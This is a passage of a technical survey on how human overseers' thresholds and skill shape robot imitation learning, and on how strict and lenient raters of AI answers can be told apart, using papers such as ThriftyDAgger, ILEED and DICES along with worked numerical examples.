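HG-DAgger derives its safety threshold from the moments when a driver took over, while ThriftyDAgger bases its thresholds on the staff's availability. If 5% of states are dangerous but the target is to request help in 1% of states, the robot will request help in only some of the dangerous ones. If the policy later becomes much safer, the thresholds fall, and the robot asks for help in states it would once have handled alone. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower target at night, when fewer operators are available, which would make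 the robots take more risks then, regardless of what anyone considers safe.

On the peg task, the policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for the human-gated HG-DAgger. But people performed more than twice as many actions per successful attempt during ThriftyDAgger's training (43.6 against 20.3), so the extra data may explain part of its higher success rate.

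Ten people supervised three simulated robots at once. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 when people had to watch all three and decide for themselves when to intervene. Participants also had time to play a memory game between requests for help.

The same study provides a rough check on how much a common alarm reduces differences between supervisors. With HG-DAgger, the average number of interventions was 10.6 with a standard deviation of 2.5, or 24% of the average. With ThriftyDAgger, it was 7.9 with a standard deviation of 2.1, or 27%. Relative to the average, the counts therefore varied about as much when the program decided when to intervene as when people did. Chance probably accounts for some of this variation, but how people steer the robot also affects where it goes next and whether it has to call for help again.

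Differences between supervisors also affect when control returns to the robot. The robot resumes only when its proposed action is close enough to the supervisor's and the risk is low. A supervisor with an unusual style will therefore tend to stay in control longer and supply more of the training data.

### Learning the alarm from a person

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, object that uncertainty often fails to match a person's judgement. In one of their driving examples, the car ahead turned suddenly and the expert took over, but the uncertainty measure did not flag the situation. In another, it flagged a curve the car could already handle.

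The AIM method starts with one or two runs in which a human decides when to intervene. It then trains a network to score actions, with a target of −1 for the expert's own actions and +1 for robot actions that differ from them by more than a set amount. Training also passes high scores back to the steps that lead up to such a difference, so the robot can call for help before it makes the mistake. As the robot learns to act like the expert, its scores fall.

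This makes the gate depend on a person's caution again. In the earlier car example, Anna disagrees with the first policy at 80 of 100 steps, and half of those are in the disputed band. Ben disagrees at 40 steps, none of them in the band. If the program spreads its calls evenly over the states where the first supervisor disagreed, half of the calls will come from the band if Anna supervises the first runs, and none will if Ben does. Whoever happens to work the first shift therefore influences what the robot asks about for the rest of training.

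The designers still mainly determine how often a robot requests help. AIM calls the expert when a state's score is higher than 95% of the scores for past states, a threshold the researchers chose. The actual rate of calls can fall if new states are less troublesome than the stored ones, and in a simple driving test the calls had stopped after 4,000 steps.

With 2,000 steps of expert involvement, AIM's driving policy succeeded in 82% of tests, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger, 61% for HG-DAgger and 84% for the expert. But the expert was a neural network. In the first runs, it took over whenever the car's action differed enough from its own, which is the rule AIM assumes. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run tests with real people. Someone who waits to see whether the car will recover, as experienced operators did in the tunnel study, would be harder to imitate.

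In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang and colleagues base the alarm on whether help is likely to work. The robot earns 1 for each step that explores new ground and −1 for each step that doesn't. A call that leads to useful help earns between 6 and 11, and a call followed by useless help earns −1. Counting only these immediate rewards, a robot that is exploring well should still call if help has more than a 29% chance of producing a small gain (6*p* − (1 − *p*) > 1). If the designers cut the bonus for useful help to a fifth of its size, the same useful call would earn 2, and the threshold would rise to 67%. The learned alarm reduced unnecessary calls and improved exploration, but its threshold again depends on numbers the designers chose.

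### Fleets in 2026

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the overseer's job between two people, who together supervise twelve real robots. A floor operator walks among the robots, resets them and presses a key when one needs a takeover. A teleoperator, who may have trained for months to work consistently, then steers that robot remotely. A vision-language model also learns to call for takeovers from the floor operator's key presses. The floor operator's threshold therefore shapes when the model calls for a takeover, while the policy copies the teleoperator's actions. On four tasks, the trained policies succeeded 80–95% of the time and worked 1.7 to 4.2 times as fast as the original model.

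If Anna and Ben divided the work this way, the permissive one, Ben, would prevail, because braking enters the training data only if the floor operator calls for a takeover and the teleoperator then brakes. When Anna is on the floor, she calls for a takeover at a risk of 0.4, but Ben is steering and proceeds, so the policy learns to proceed. When they swap roles, Ben never calls at 0.4, so Anna never gets to brake there. In a car with a brake pedal for each of them, either could stop the car alone. Zhai and colleagues also train on stretches in which a robot made good progress alone, which would reinforce the policy's habit of proceeding.

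Other fleets rely less on corrections. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots doing eight tasks, such as making tea and restocking shelves. Human interventions were optional, and the policy also learned from its own successes and failures by reinforcement learning. It averaged a 95% success rate.

Wang and colleagues also warn against averaging results. If one of five recorded ways to continue from a state succeeds and four fail, the average value of 0.2 hides that the robot could succeed by choosing well. Their program therefore learns the distribution of values and uses a high quantile of it. The only reward is 1 for completing the task, so careful and reckless successes count the same, except that discounting lowers the value of slower ones.

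*Learning from Fleet Experience* used human takeovers at first to train its 96 robots. Later, people only reset the robots and labelled each run a success or a failure. After a failure, the program took up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end, looked for similar moments in successful runs, and trained more often on what the robots did in those moments. On a phone-packaging task, this raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%.

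No overseer has an intervention threshold in that second stage, but the first stage can still affect what the robots learn. If the early takeovers taught them to be as careful as Anna, most of their successful runs will be careful ones, and the program will keep copying them. Further training is unlikely to remove that caution unless it makes runs fail. The people who label the runs have the most direct influence at this stage, because they decide whether a badly folded box counts as a success.

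## Estimating how reliable each teacher is

Fleet policies usually train on every overseer's actions as if all overseers were equally skilled. If the recordings show who did what, a program can compare the overseers to estimate each one's skill, and then rely more on the skilled ones. In most of this research, the overseers demonstrate whole tasks instead of taking over from a machine.

### One best policy, followed more or less reliably

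Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that everybody is trying to follow the same best policy, but that some people manage it more often than others. In their method, ILEED, each person has an expertise level, ρ, between 0 and 1. If there are *N* actions to choose from, then:

**chance of an action = ρ × its chance under the best policy + (1 − ρ) ÷ N**

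ρ ranges from 0, for someone who acts at random, to 1, for someone who follows the best policy. Suppose the best policy takes the first of three actions 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A person with a ρ of 0.14 takes the first action 40% of the time and each of the others 30%. If this person and a perfect expert supply equal amounts of data, behaviour cloning learns to take the first action 60% of the time, while ILEED can recover the original 80%.

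It can't do so from one situation alone. The same recordings would also fit a more decisive policy, with chances of 90%, 5% and 5%, if the expert's ρ were 0.82 and the other person's 0.12. ILEED can narrow this down by linking situations that need the same skills. It describes each state by the skills it requires and each person by how good they are at those skills:

**ρ = sigmoid(skills the state requires · skills the person has)**

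The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The sigmoid function turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. A person with skills of (50, −1.79) has a ρ of almost 1 in a state that requires only the first skill, and 0.14 in a state that requires only the second. For continuous actions, such as a robot arm's movements, the policy predicts a blend of bell curves, and low expertise makes the curves wider.

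The program learns all of this together:

1. It starts with rough guesses for the policy, the skills each state requires and the skills each person has.
2. For each recorded step, it works out how likely that person was to take the action they took.
3. It adjusts all three guesses to make the recorded actions more likely, and repeats from step 2.

Nobody has to grade the demonstrators or write a reward function. Fixing every ρ at 1 would reduce the method to behaviour cloning.

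In one simulated test, an agent had to cross a grid without hitting obstacles. Of its ten programmed demonstrators, one was nearly perfect and nine acted almost at random. ILEED's policy earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for behaviour cloning. When all ten demonstrators were nearly perfect, ILEED earned 0.94 and cloning still earned only 0.63. The demonstrators hardly differed in skill in that case, so some of ILEED's advantage must come from something other than identifying the better ones. The model's ability to treat an occasional stray action as noise may help.

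Another test put three tasks in a row. Each of three demonstrators was an expert at one task and acted almost at random in the other two. ILEED scored 0.70, the best demonstrator 0.44 and behaviour cloning 0.10. When ILEED was limited to one expertise level per demonstrator across all states, it scored 0.19. In the paper's other experiments, letting expertise vary by state brought no improvement, so Beliaev and colleagues used one level per demonstrator. The programmed demonstrators in all these tests made random mistakes, as the formula assumes.

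### When mistakes are habits

People's mistakes are often habitual, so Pan and colleagues treat bad behaviour as a policy of its own, which everyone follows some of the time. The first stage of their method, LEOS-IL, infers which actions are good from who tends to perform them. Suppose 90% of one person's actions are good and 10% of another's, and both supply the same amount of data. The first person then performed 90% of all the good actions and 10% of all the bad ones. A program that predicts who performed an action can therefore be used to estimate how likely the action is to be good.

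But the program doesn't know anyone's expertise in advance, so it has to estimate expertise and the quality of actions together:

1. It gives each person a random expertise level between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. It trains a network to score actions from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), so that the scores and expertise levels together predict who performed each action.
3. It sets each person's expertise to the share of their actions that score above 0.5, and repeats from step 2.
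4. If everyone ends up with nearly the same expertise, it starts again with new random levels.
5. An expert checks the labels of five actions. If most are wrong, the program swaps "good" and "bad" throughout.

The expert is needed because the recordings show two kinds of behaviour but not which one is good. Asking the expert one question worked about as well as asking five.

In the second stage, the policy practises in a simulator by reinforcement learning, without anyone answering questions. The reward for each action is −log(1 − score), so a score of 0.9 gives a reward of 2.3 and a score of 0.5 gives 0.7. The program also keeps improving the scoring network, using the policy's own attempts as examples of bad behaviour.

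Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL with six programmed demonstrators, who supplied 5,000 steps each. Their data mixed the actions of a fully trained policy with those of a partly trained one. These are the average rewards for a simulated four-legged robot:

| Method | Expertise from 0.1 to 0.9 | Expertise from 0.05 to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1,342 | 1,473 |
| ILEED | 1,428 | 1,377 |
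| GAIL | 1,387 | 1,440 |
| LEOS-IL | 6,085 | 5,932 |

ILEED did about as well as behaviour cloning, probably because a partly trained policy's mistakes are systematic rather than random. Neither method trained by interacting with the simulator, either. But GAIL, an older method that treats all the recordings as equally good, did and scored no better, so LEOS-IL's success can't come from simulator training alone.

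However, LEOS-IL's second stage also requires a setting for what share of the recorded actions to treat as good, and the researchers set it to the true share. In the low-expertise test, the true share was 10%, and changing the setting to 20% cut the average reward from 5,932 to 1,756. The first stage's estimates wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because they put the six demonstrators' average expertise at about 20%.

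### What people meant to do

Counter-BC, the method in Sagheb and Losey's *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), assumes that the action a person meant to take lies within a distance Δ of the one they took. The designer chooses a single Δ for the whole dataset rather than estimating anyone's skill. If the largest possible action has a size of 1, Sagheb and Losey recommend a Δ of about 0.2 for experts and 0.5 for novices.

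For each recorded action, the program samples alternatives within a distance Δ. Training then favours policies that confidently choose an action within that range. Neural networks tend to produce similar actions in similar states, so the policy settles on a simple rule that stays close to the recordings. When Δ is 0, the method is behaviour cloning. If Δ is too large, the policy becomes too simple for the task and can do worse than cloning.

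Suppose that at the same point on the road, Anna presses the brake to 0.7 of its full travel and Ben to 0.3. With a Δ of 0.4, any brake position from 0.3 to 0.7 is acceptable for both recordings, and what people did in similar situations determines where in that range the policy ends up. With a Δ of 0.1, no position is acceptable for both. Sagheb and Losey expect the policy to adopt just one habit when people demonstrate clearly different ones.

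Twenty people demonstrated three simulated tasks: driving through an intersection, balancing a pole on a cart, and racing a car. Across tests with these people and with programmed demonstrators, Counter-BC scored 10% higher than behaviour cloning at the intersection and 39% higher at balancing the pole. In the race it scored about 25 times as high, mostly because behaviour cloning had learned so little.

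The same people also each spent two minutes using a joystick to play air hockey with a real robot arm. The researchers pooled these recordings and trained policies on samples equivalent to 10 to 160 seconds of play. Over 50 rounds of training and testing, Counter-BC's policies hit the puck more often than those of three other methods (p < 0.001 for each comparison). One of these was a simplified ILEED, whose policies often missed the puck and stayed near their starting position. But this version had no information about who recorded which actions, so the experiment doesn't show how well estimating each person's expertise would have worked.

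Sagheb and Losey recommend Counter-BC for people who share an intention but differ in skill. They suggest separating the recordings by goal first if people have different goals.

### Two cautious drivers and a permissive one

ILEED, LEOS-IL and Counter-BC all treat disagreement mainly as error around one right way to act. If people disagree about how much risk to accept, this assumption can make a steady driver look unskilled. The example below follows from ILEED's formula, but nobody has tested it in an experiment.

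Anna, Ben and a third driver, Dan, each demonstrate 100 steps in the learner car. Anna and Ben keep their thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6, and Dan has the same threshold as Anna. None of them makes a mistake by their own standard, so they disagree only at the 40 steps in the disputed band, where Anna and Dan brake and Ben proceeds.

With two actions, a person with expertise ρ agrees with a decisive best policy (1 + ρ)/2 of the time. If the best policy brakes in the disputed band, Anna and Dan always agree with it, so their expertise is 1. Ben agrees 60% of the time, so his is 0.2. If the best policy proceeds there, Ben's expertise is 1 and the other two have 0.2. All three could also be experts, with a best policy that brakes two thirds of the time there.

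The program chooses the explanation that makes the recordings most likely. In this table, misfit is minus the natural logarithm of that likelihood, so lower is better:

| In the disputed band, the best policy | Anna's ρ | Dan's ρ | Ben's ρ | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brakes | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 67 |
| proceeds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 135 |
| brakes two thirds of the time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 76 |

ILEED therefore learns to brake and estimates Ben to have almost no skill. If we replace Dan with a second permissive driver, ILEED learns to proceed and estimates Anna's expertise at 0.2, even though she drives exactly as before.

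The result also depends on the sizes of the two groups. If the minority supplies more than 40% of the steps, the best fit treats everyone as an expert, and the car sometimes brakes and sometimes proceeds in the same situation. If expertise can vary by state, any majority is enough for its habit to prevail, and Ben's estimated expertise is 1 outside the disputed band and 0 inside it. The version of ILEED for continuous actions might avoid the problem, since a blend of bell curves can represent both habits.

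The recordings contain signs that Ben does not lack skill. If his expertise were 0.2 everywhere, we would expect him to disagree with the others at about 24 of the 60 undisputed steps, but he never does. If it were 0 in the disputed band, he would choose at random there, but he proceeds all 40 times. The probability of doing so at random is about one in a trillion. Engineers could therefore check whether a person's supposed errors are too consistent to come from a lack of skill.

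The outcome of LEOS-IL could depend on which expert answers the five questions. If the program sorts braking and proceeding in the disputed band into "good" and "bad", an expert as permissive as Ben would call proceeding good, even if most demonstrators braked. The program also restarts whenever everyone's expertise comes out nearly equal. If three people are equally skilled, it will keep searching for a difference between them and may pick up a difference in caution.

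### Adding a personal attitude to risk

A tower-building experiment shows the same confusion in real people. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) offered people 20 points for a stable tower of cups, or 105 points for a tower that fell 80% of the time and earned nothing when it did. The risky tower was worth 21 points on average, one more than the stable one, but ten people building with a robot arm chose the stable one in 75% of trials.

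Robots often use a model in which people usually choose the option with the higher average reward and sometimes choose another by chance. With enough noise, this model can predict that people will choose the stable tower close to half of the time, as if at random, but never more than half.

Kwon and colleagues instead used a model from behavioural economics, with extra parameters for how people perceive gains, losses and probabilities. One of them, λ, is how much a loss counts compared with a gain of the same size. We can apply this to the car if we treat the risk, *r*, as the probability that proceeding ends badly. Suppose proceeding gains 1 if it goes well and loses 1 if it doesn't, while braking earns 0. A driver then proceeds if (1 − *r*) is greater than λ*r*, which means:

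**r < 1 / (1 + λ)**

Anna's threshold of 0.2 corresponds to a λ of 4, and Ben's threshold of 0.6 to a λ of about 0.67. The model now fits both of them perfectly, and we don't have to assume that either is unskilled.

Kwon and colleagues also asked 30 people whether they would stop at a yellow light. Most said they would stop even if the light had only a 5% chance of turning red in time, although driving on was then the better choice on average. The model with risk parameters predicted these answers much better than the noise model did. When the chance was 95% and stopping was the better choice, the two models predicted answers about equally well.

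With little data, a program may fit the extra parameters to chance patterns. It also needs to know the rewards and probabilities that people face. Kwon and colleagues fitted their model to the choices of whole groups, and used it to predict people and plan around them. Somebody training a policy this way would have to estimate λ for each overseer and choose a λ for the policy.

### Checking people against known answers and outcomes

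A reference task with known answers can reveal mistakes that most people share. To test MIND MELD in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) had 34 people watch 12 recorded drives in a simulator and turn a steering wheel to show how they would correct the car. A path-planning program had already computed the best steering for every moment.

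A neural network learned a description of each person's style from the differences and used it to correct their steering. This improved people's corrections by 63% on a drive left out of the training. The learned styles correlated strongly with whether people turned the wheel too far or not far enough, and with whether they reacted early or late. If most people react late, ILEED may learn to react late too, whereas MIND MELD would detect the delay because its correct answers don't come from the group.

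But those answers can also reflect somebody's attitude to risk. The planner looked for the shortest path around the obstacles, so the network might treat a cautious driver's wider margin as a steering error. Schrum and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one best solution, and give the example of drivers who prefer a scenic route to a fast one. They had not yet trained a policy on the corrected steering.

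A safer reference task would include only situations where cautious and permissive people agree. Anna, Ben and Dan would all get full marks on the 60 undisputed steps, so an engineer would know that Ben's choices in the disputed band don't come from a general lack of skill.

Outcomes can also help show how reliable a teacher is, as with MEGA-DAgger's scores for safety and speed. Suppose that Ben proceeds 1,000 times in the disputed band, saving three seconds each time, and has two near misses. If he expected none, he is misjudging the risk. If he expected about two, he is judging it well, but somebody still has to decide whether saving 50 minutes is worth two near misses.

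### When people really do differ in skill

On many tasks, people differ mainly in skill, and estimating that skill can work well even without known answers or outcomes. Beliaev and colleagues tested this with chess endgames from an online database. They divided the players into five groups by rating and gave ILEED only the positions and moves. ILEED ranked the groups correctly, with estimated expertise levels of 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329 from weakest to strongest. It played poorly, but better than behaviour cloning. By a chess program's evaluation, it lost the equivalent of 3.27 pawns per move, compared with 4.00 for cloning.

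Robot datasets increasingly come from many people. RoboTurk, for example, collected demonstrations from 54. Robomimic's multi-human dataset includes 50 demonstrations of each task from each of six operators, two of whom the researchers classed as "better", two as "okay" and two as "worse". Beliaev and colleagues used a simulated task in which a robot arm has to place a square nut on a rod. They compared ILEED with a form of behaviour cloning that remembers recent states. These are the success rates in percent:

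| Operators | Behaviour cloning | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39.3 | 46.7 |
| Okay | 45.3 | 53.3 |
| Better | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Worse and okay | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Worse and better | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Okay and better | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| All six | 78.0 | 78.0 |

ILEED averaged 66.4%, compared with 61.6% for cloning. Its advantage shrank as more groups were mixed, from about 7 percentage points within a single group to about 4 with two groups and zero with all six operators. We would expect the opposite if the advantage came from telling skilled operators from unskilled ones. The amount of data may explain this, since each group adds 100 demonstrations and ILEED may help more when data are scarce. With only three training runs per result, some of the differences could also be due to chance.

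Adding the weaker operators' demonstrations to those of the better ones also helped without any weighting. It raised behaviour cloning's success rate from 66.0% to 73.3%, more than ILEED achieved with the better operators' demonstrations alone. Discarding the demonstrations of everyone with a low skill estimate could therefore do more harm than pooling them with the rest, even when the estimates are right.

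## Strict and lenient raters of AI answers

Like overseers, people who label recorded chatbot answers as safe or unsafe differ in their threshold for objecting and in how well they recognise what deserves an objection. But raters give a verdict on every answer, whereas an overseer's silence has to be interpreted. The conversation is also already over, so a verdict, unlike a takeover, can't change what happens next. This means strict and lenient raters can judge the same answers. A label doesn't include a correction, though, so it doesn't show what the rater would have preferred.

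### Separating strictness from skill

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, treats every item as giving the rater some amount of evidence of harm. The rater flags the item if the evidence exceeds a personal cut-off. Say that the evidence has a mean of 0 for safe answers and 2 for unsafe ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Anna and Ben now work as raters and read this evidence equally well, but Anna's cut-off is 0.5 and Ben's is 1.5:

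| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers flagged | 93% | 69% |
| Safe answers flagged | 31% | 7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 81% |
| All answers flagged, if 10% are unsafe | 37% | 13% |
| Ordinary accuracy, if 10% are unsafe | 72% | 91% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe answers flagged and the share of safe answers passed. It is the same for both raters, although Anna flags nearly three times as many answers. Ordinary accuracy makes Anna look much less competent, but only because most answers are safe and her mistakes are mostly false alarms.

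*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that have to decide when to act, gives the usual formulas for the two quantities:

**sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

**criterion: c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))**

The hit rate is the share of unsafe answers that a rater flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe answers that the rater flags. The function z converts a proportion to a number of standard deviations, so 93% becomes 1.5 and 31% becomes −0.5. Anna and Ben both have a d′ of 2, but *c* is −0.5 for Anna and +0.5 for Ben. The same formulas work for the three driving instructors at the junction. Anna and Ben each had a d′ of 2.3 there. Carla, who missed as many dangers as Ben and interrupted as often as Anna, had a d′ of 1.3.

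A rater's cut-off can reflect their values or how many answers they expect to be unsafe, and the labels alone don't show which. If 10% of answers are unsafe, an answer exactly at Anna's cut-off has odds of about 1 to 24 of being unsafe. Flagging it makes sense if passing an unsafe answer (a miss) is at least 24 times as bad as flagging a safe one (a false alarm). At Ben's cut-off, the odds are about 1 to 3, so he behaves as if a miss were only about three times as bad. But Anna and Ben could also agree that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Anna's cut-off would then be right if she expected 23% of answers to be unsafe, and Ben's if he expected 4%.

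The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for safe and unsafe answers. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version without this assumption. That version probably suits safety ratings better, because unsafe answers range from slightly rude to dangerous. If the standard deviation for unsafe answers were 1.5, the simple formula would give Anna a d′ of 1.5 and Ben 1.8, so a difference in strictness would look like a difference in skill. Ratings on a scale help detect this problem, because each step of the scale works as a separate cut-off.

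Strictness seems the easier of the two to change, at least in machines. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that a language model's standing instructions had more effect on how readily it refused requests than on how well its refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones.

### One strictness for every question?

With enough ratings, researchers can estimate each person's strictness directly. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a dataset in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments on ten questions, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Their model predicts which of two neighbouring answers a rater will choose:

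**log odds of the more hateful answer = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's leniency − height of the step**

The paper's term for the third quantity is "severity", but a higher value makes a rater *less* likely to call something hateful. If one rater's value is 1 lower than another's, the stricter rater has 2.7 times the odds of choosing the more hateful answer. The model has no separate number for skill, so an erratic rater shows up as someone whose answers fit the model badly.

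Sachdeva and Boudol also had 33 language models rate 70 of the comments. More capable models tended to be more lenient (correlation 0.52). But a single number can't fully describe a rater's leniency, which can vary by question. In a comparison of nine models with people, the models had a much higher threshold for questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide than for milder ones. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports something similar for ratings of chatbot answers. The models it compared agreed fairly closely on violence, but one marked most answers in another category unsafe, on the grounds that a chatbot should not give such advice in regulated fields.

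### A table of errors for each rater

To calculate hit rates and false-alarm rates, we need to know which answers are really unsafe. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates without knowing the correct answers. Their example was medical records, where several doctors may record different histories for the same patient.

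Their model gives each rater a table of the probability that they choose each label, given an item's true category. With only two labels, the rater's hit rate and false-alarm rate determine the whole table. The model also estimates how common each category is.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example with three raters, which we can translate into safety labels. Suppose that 20% of answers are unsafe, and that the raters have these tables:

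| | Flags unsafe answers | Flags safe answers | Label for this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 75% | 40% | unsafe |
| Second rater | 65% | 30% | unsafe |
| Third rater | 90% | 20% | safe |

The odds that the answer is unsafe start at 1 to 4. The first rater's flag multiplies them by 1.9 (75 divided by 40), and the second's multiplies them by 2.2. The third rater passes 10% of unsafe answers and 80% of safe ones, so this rater's "safe" divides the odds by 8. The probability that the answer is unsafe is therefore 11%, even though two of the three raters flagged it.

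The program has to estimate the tables and the true labels together, so it uses expectation maximisation, as I-SABL does. It first treats each answer's most common label as true and uses these labels to calculate the raters' tables and the share of unsafe answers. It then uses the tables to recalculate the probability that each answer is unsafe, as in the example, and alternates between these two calculations until the results stop changing.

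Passonneau and Carpenter tried this on a language task in which up to 25 online workers chose the meaning of a word in a sentence. For most sentences, the model assigned a high probability to one meaning, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed. Collecting the labels cost less than half as much as the conventional approach.

The model can also handle raters who differ in strictness. With the tables from the signal detection example, a flag from Ben is 10-to-1 evidence that an answer is unsafe, and a flag from Anna is 3-to-1 evidence. If only Anna flags an answer, her flag and Ben's "safe" cancel exactly, and the probability that the answer is unsafe stays at its initial 10%. The model would label such an answer safe because most answers in the collection are safe, and would label it unsafe if most were unsafe.

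When both flag an answer, the model is overconfident. It multiplies the two pieces of evidence to get 78%, but if Anna and Ben respond to the same evidence, she flags everything he flags, so her agreement adds nothing and the correct figure is 53%. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the assumption that fails here, that raters' errors are independent once we know the true label. The model also assumes that a rater behaves the same way throughout.

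More fundamentally, it assumes that every answer has one true label, so it can wrongly treat the majority's threshold as the truth, as ILEED can. If Anna, Dan and Ben rate 100 answers with the same risks and thresholds as in the driving example, the model can fit their labels perfectly by estimating that Ben misses half of the unsafe answers. A good fit is therefore not evidence that a true label exists. Still, the table is more informative than ILEED's single expertise score, because it shows that Ben's supposed errors all go in one direction.

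### Whether a higher score means more harm

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) studies people who rated harm on a five-point scale. It doesn't assume that everyone perceives harm the same way. It examines how closely each group's scores follow a chosen reference, which it calls responsiveness to severity.

Their main dataset comes from *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), for which Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited 637 people in 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images, together with the prompts that produced them. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because the researchers favored images on which trained raters had disagreed.

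The groups differed somewhat in how strict they were. A woman's score for harm to herself was higher than a man's with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest age group compared with the oldest. These gaps are small, and members of the same group also disagree a lot, but the gaps can change verdicts. In simulated panels of five, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 images that panels of other raters passed, out of 450 in the bias category.

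Mishra and colleagues measure responsiveness in two ways:

- Monotonic precision area (MPA) measures whether each step up the scale goes with a larger share of images that the reference calls unsafe.
- Weighted recall area (WRA) is the chance that a random unsafe image gets a higher score than a random safe one. Ties count as failures.

Suppose one rater scores images from 0 to 4, and the reference labels as unsafe 10% of the images scored 0, 30% of those scored 1, 50% of those scored 2, 70% of those scored 3 and 90% of those scored 4. This rater's MPA is 0.67. Another rater gives 0 to images that seem harmless and picks a number from 1 to 4 at random for the rest, so the shares are 10% at 0 and 60% at every other score. The second rater's MPA is only 0.33, because images scored 4 are no more likely to be unsafe than images scored 1.

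WRA doesn't fully separate skill from strictness. If Anna and Ben use only "safe" and "unsafe", both have a WRA of 0.65. But a third rater who reads the evidence equally well and has a cut-off of 2.5 would get 0.31, because this rater labels most unsafe answers "safe". In a simulation by Mishra and colleagues, raters who moved some of their scores down the scale also had a much lower WRA, while their MPA hardly changed. A group can therefore have a low WRA because it is lenient, or because it can't tell harmful images from harmless ones.

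Which groups score lowest depends on the reference labels. When the researchers used labels from trained raters who followed written guidelines, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest MPA, but their WRA was similar to that of other groups. For sexual images, for example, Latinx raters had an MPA of 0.34 and a WRA of 0.62, compared with 0.45 and 0.64 for White raters. When the researchers compared the same ratings with those of the other crowd raters instead, Black groups had the lowest scores on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may cover harms to historically marginalised groups better than the crowd's collective judgement does.

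Some of the finer comparisons in Mishra and colleagues' paper are less well supported, such as the claim that Latinx and Black raters were the most responsive to bias, measured against the trained raters. Black raters had the lowest WRA of the five ethnic groups on those images (0.48), and their combined score was only 0.002 higher than White raters', well within the margin of error.

Mishra and colleagues also applied the measures to 107,620 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Groups that considered religion important had a lower MPA, and an earlier analysis of the same data had found that religious people tended to give higher toxicity scores. Higher scores from these groups were a weaker sign that other raters would object. These groups may have used the scale less carefully or objected to different things. Mishra and colleagues say that measures like theirs can't explain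 why groups differ, and that researchers need to ask people or look at the items.

### Learning a rater's unwritten rules

To find out what people object to, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, fit a small, readable model to each rater's labels. They call it an annotator policy model:

1. A language model lists everything in a set of texts that could matter for safety. After merging similar entries, the researchers had 483 concepts, such as "ammunition".
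2. A program records which concepts occur in each text, on average about ten.
3. For each rater, a program learns which concepts or combinations of concepts predict an "unsafe" label. Any text that matches none of the rater's rules counts as safe.

Comparing two raters then means listing the rules that only one of them has. As a test, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The rules unique to the first copy's model were all about drugs, and those unique to the second's were all about weapons.

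They also had five language models label texts about drugs, weapons and banned substances without such instructions. Each pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of the texts. This figure doesn't show whether some models were better at the task. Anna and Ben, who have equal sensitivity, would disagree on 24% of answers.

The policy models predicted these labels with 71–83% accuracy on the first dataset and 74–80% on a second, although the paper's abstract reports over 80%. On the first dataset, a policy model was therefore wrong about its own rater in 17–29% of cases, at least as often as most pairs of raters disagreed with each other. The version with explicit rules caught 47–78% of the texts in that dataset that the language models had labelled unsafe. A rule that appears in only one policy model may be a fitting error, so the researchers checked some rules by editing texts to remove the concepts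 that had triggered them. The rater and its policy model gave the same verdict on most of the edited texts.

### What 123 people objected to

Oesterling and colleagues then turned to human raters in the DICES dataset. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had asked people to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. In the part used here, 123 raters in the United States each judged the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations.

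The raters answered 16 questions about each reply, and a single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. This rule makes ratings stricter, because someone who wrongly and independently answers "yes" to 2% of questions would call 28% of harmless replies unsafe (1 − 0.98^16). Even so, the crowd was more lenient than the safety experts who also labelled the conversations. In 30% of conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority of the crowd did not. The reverse happened in 4%.

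Oesterling and colleagues compared each person's rules with rules learned from the experts' labels, and found three recurring differences:

- Some people objected whenever the *user* wrote something harmful, even if the chatbot's reply was fine.
- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Some objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

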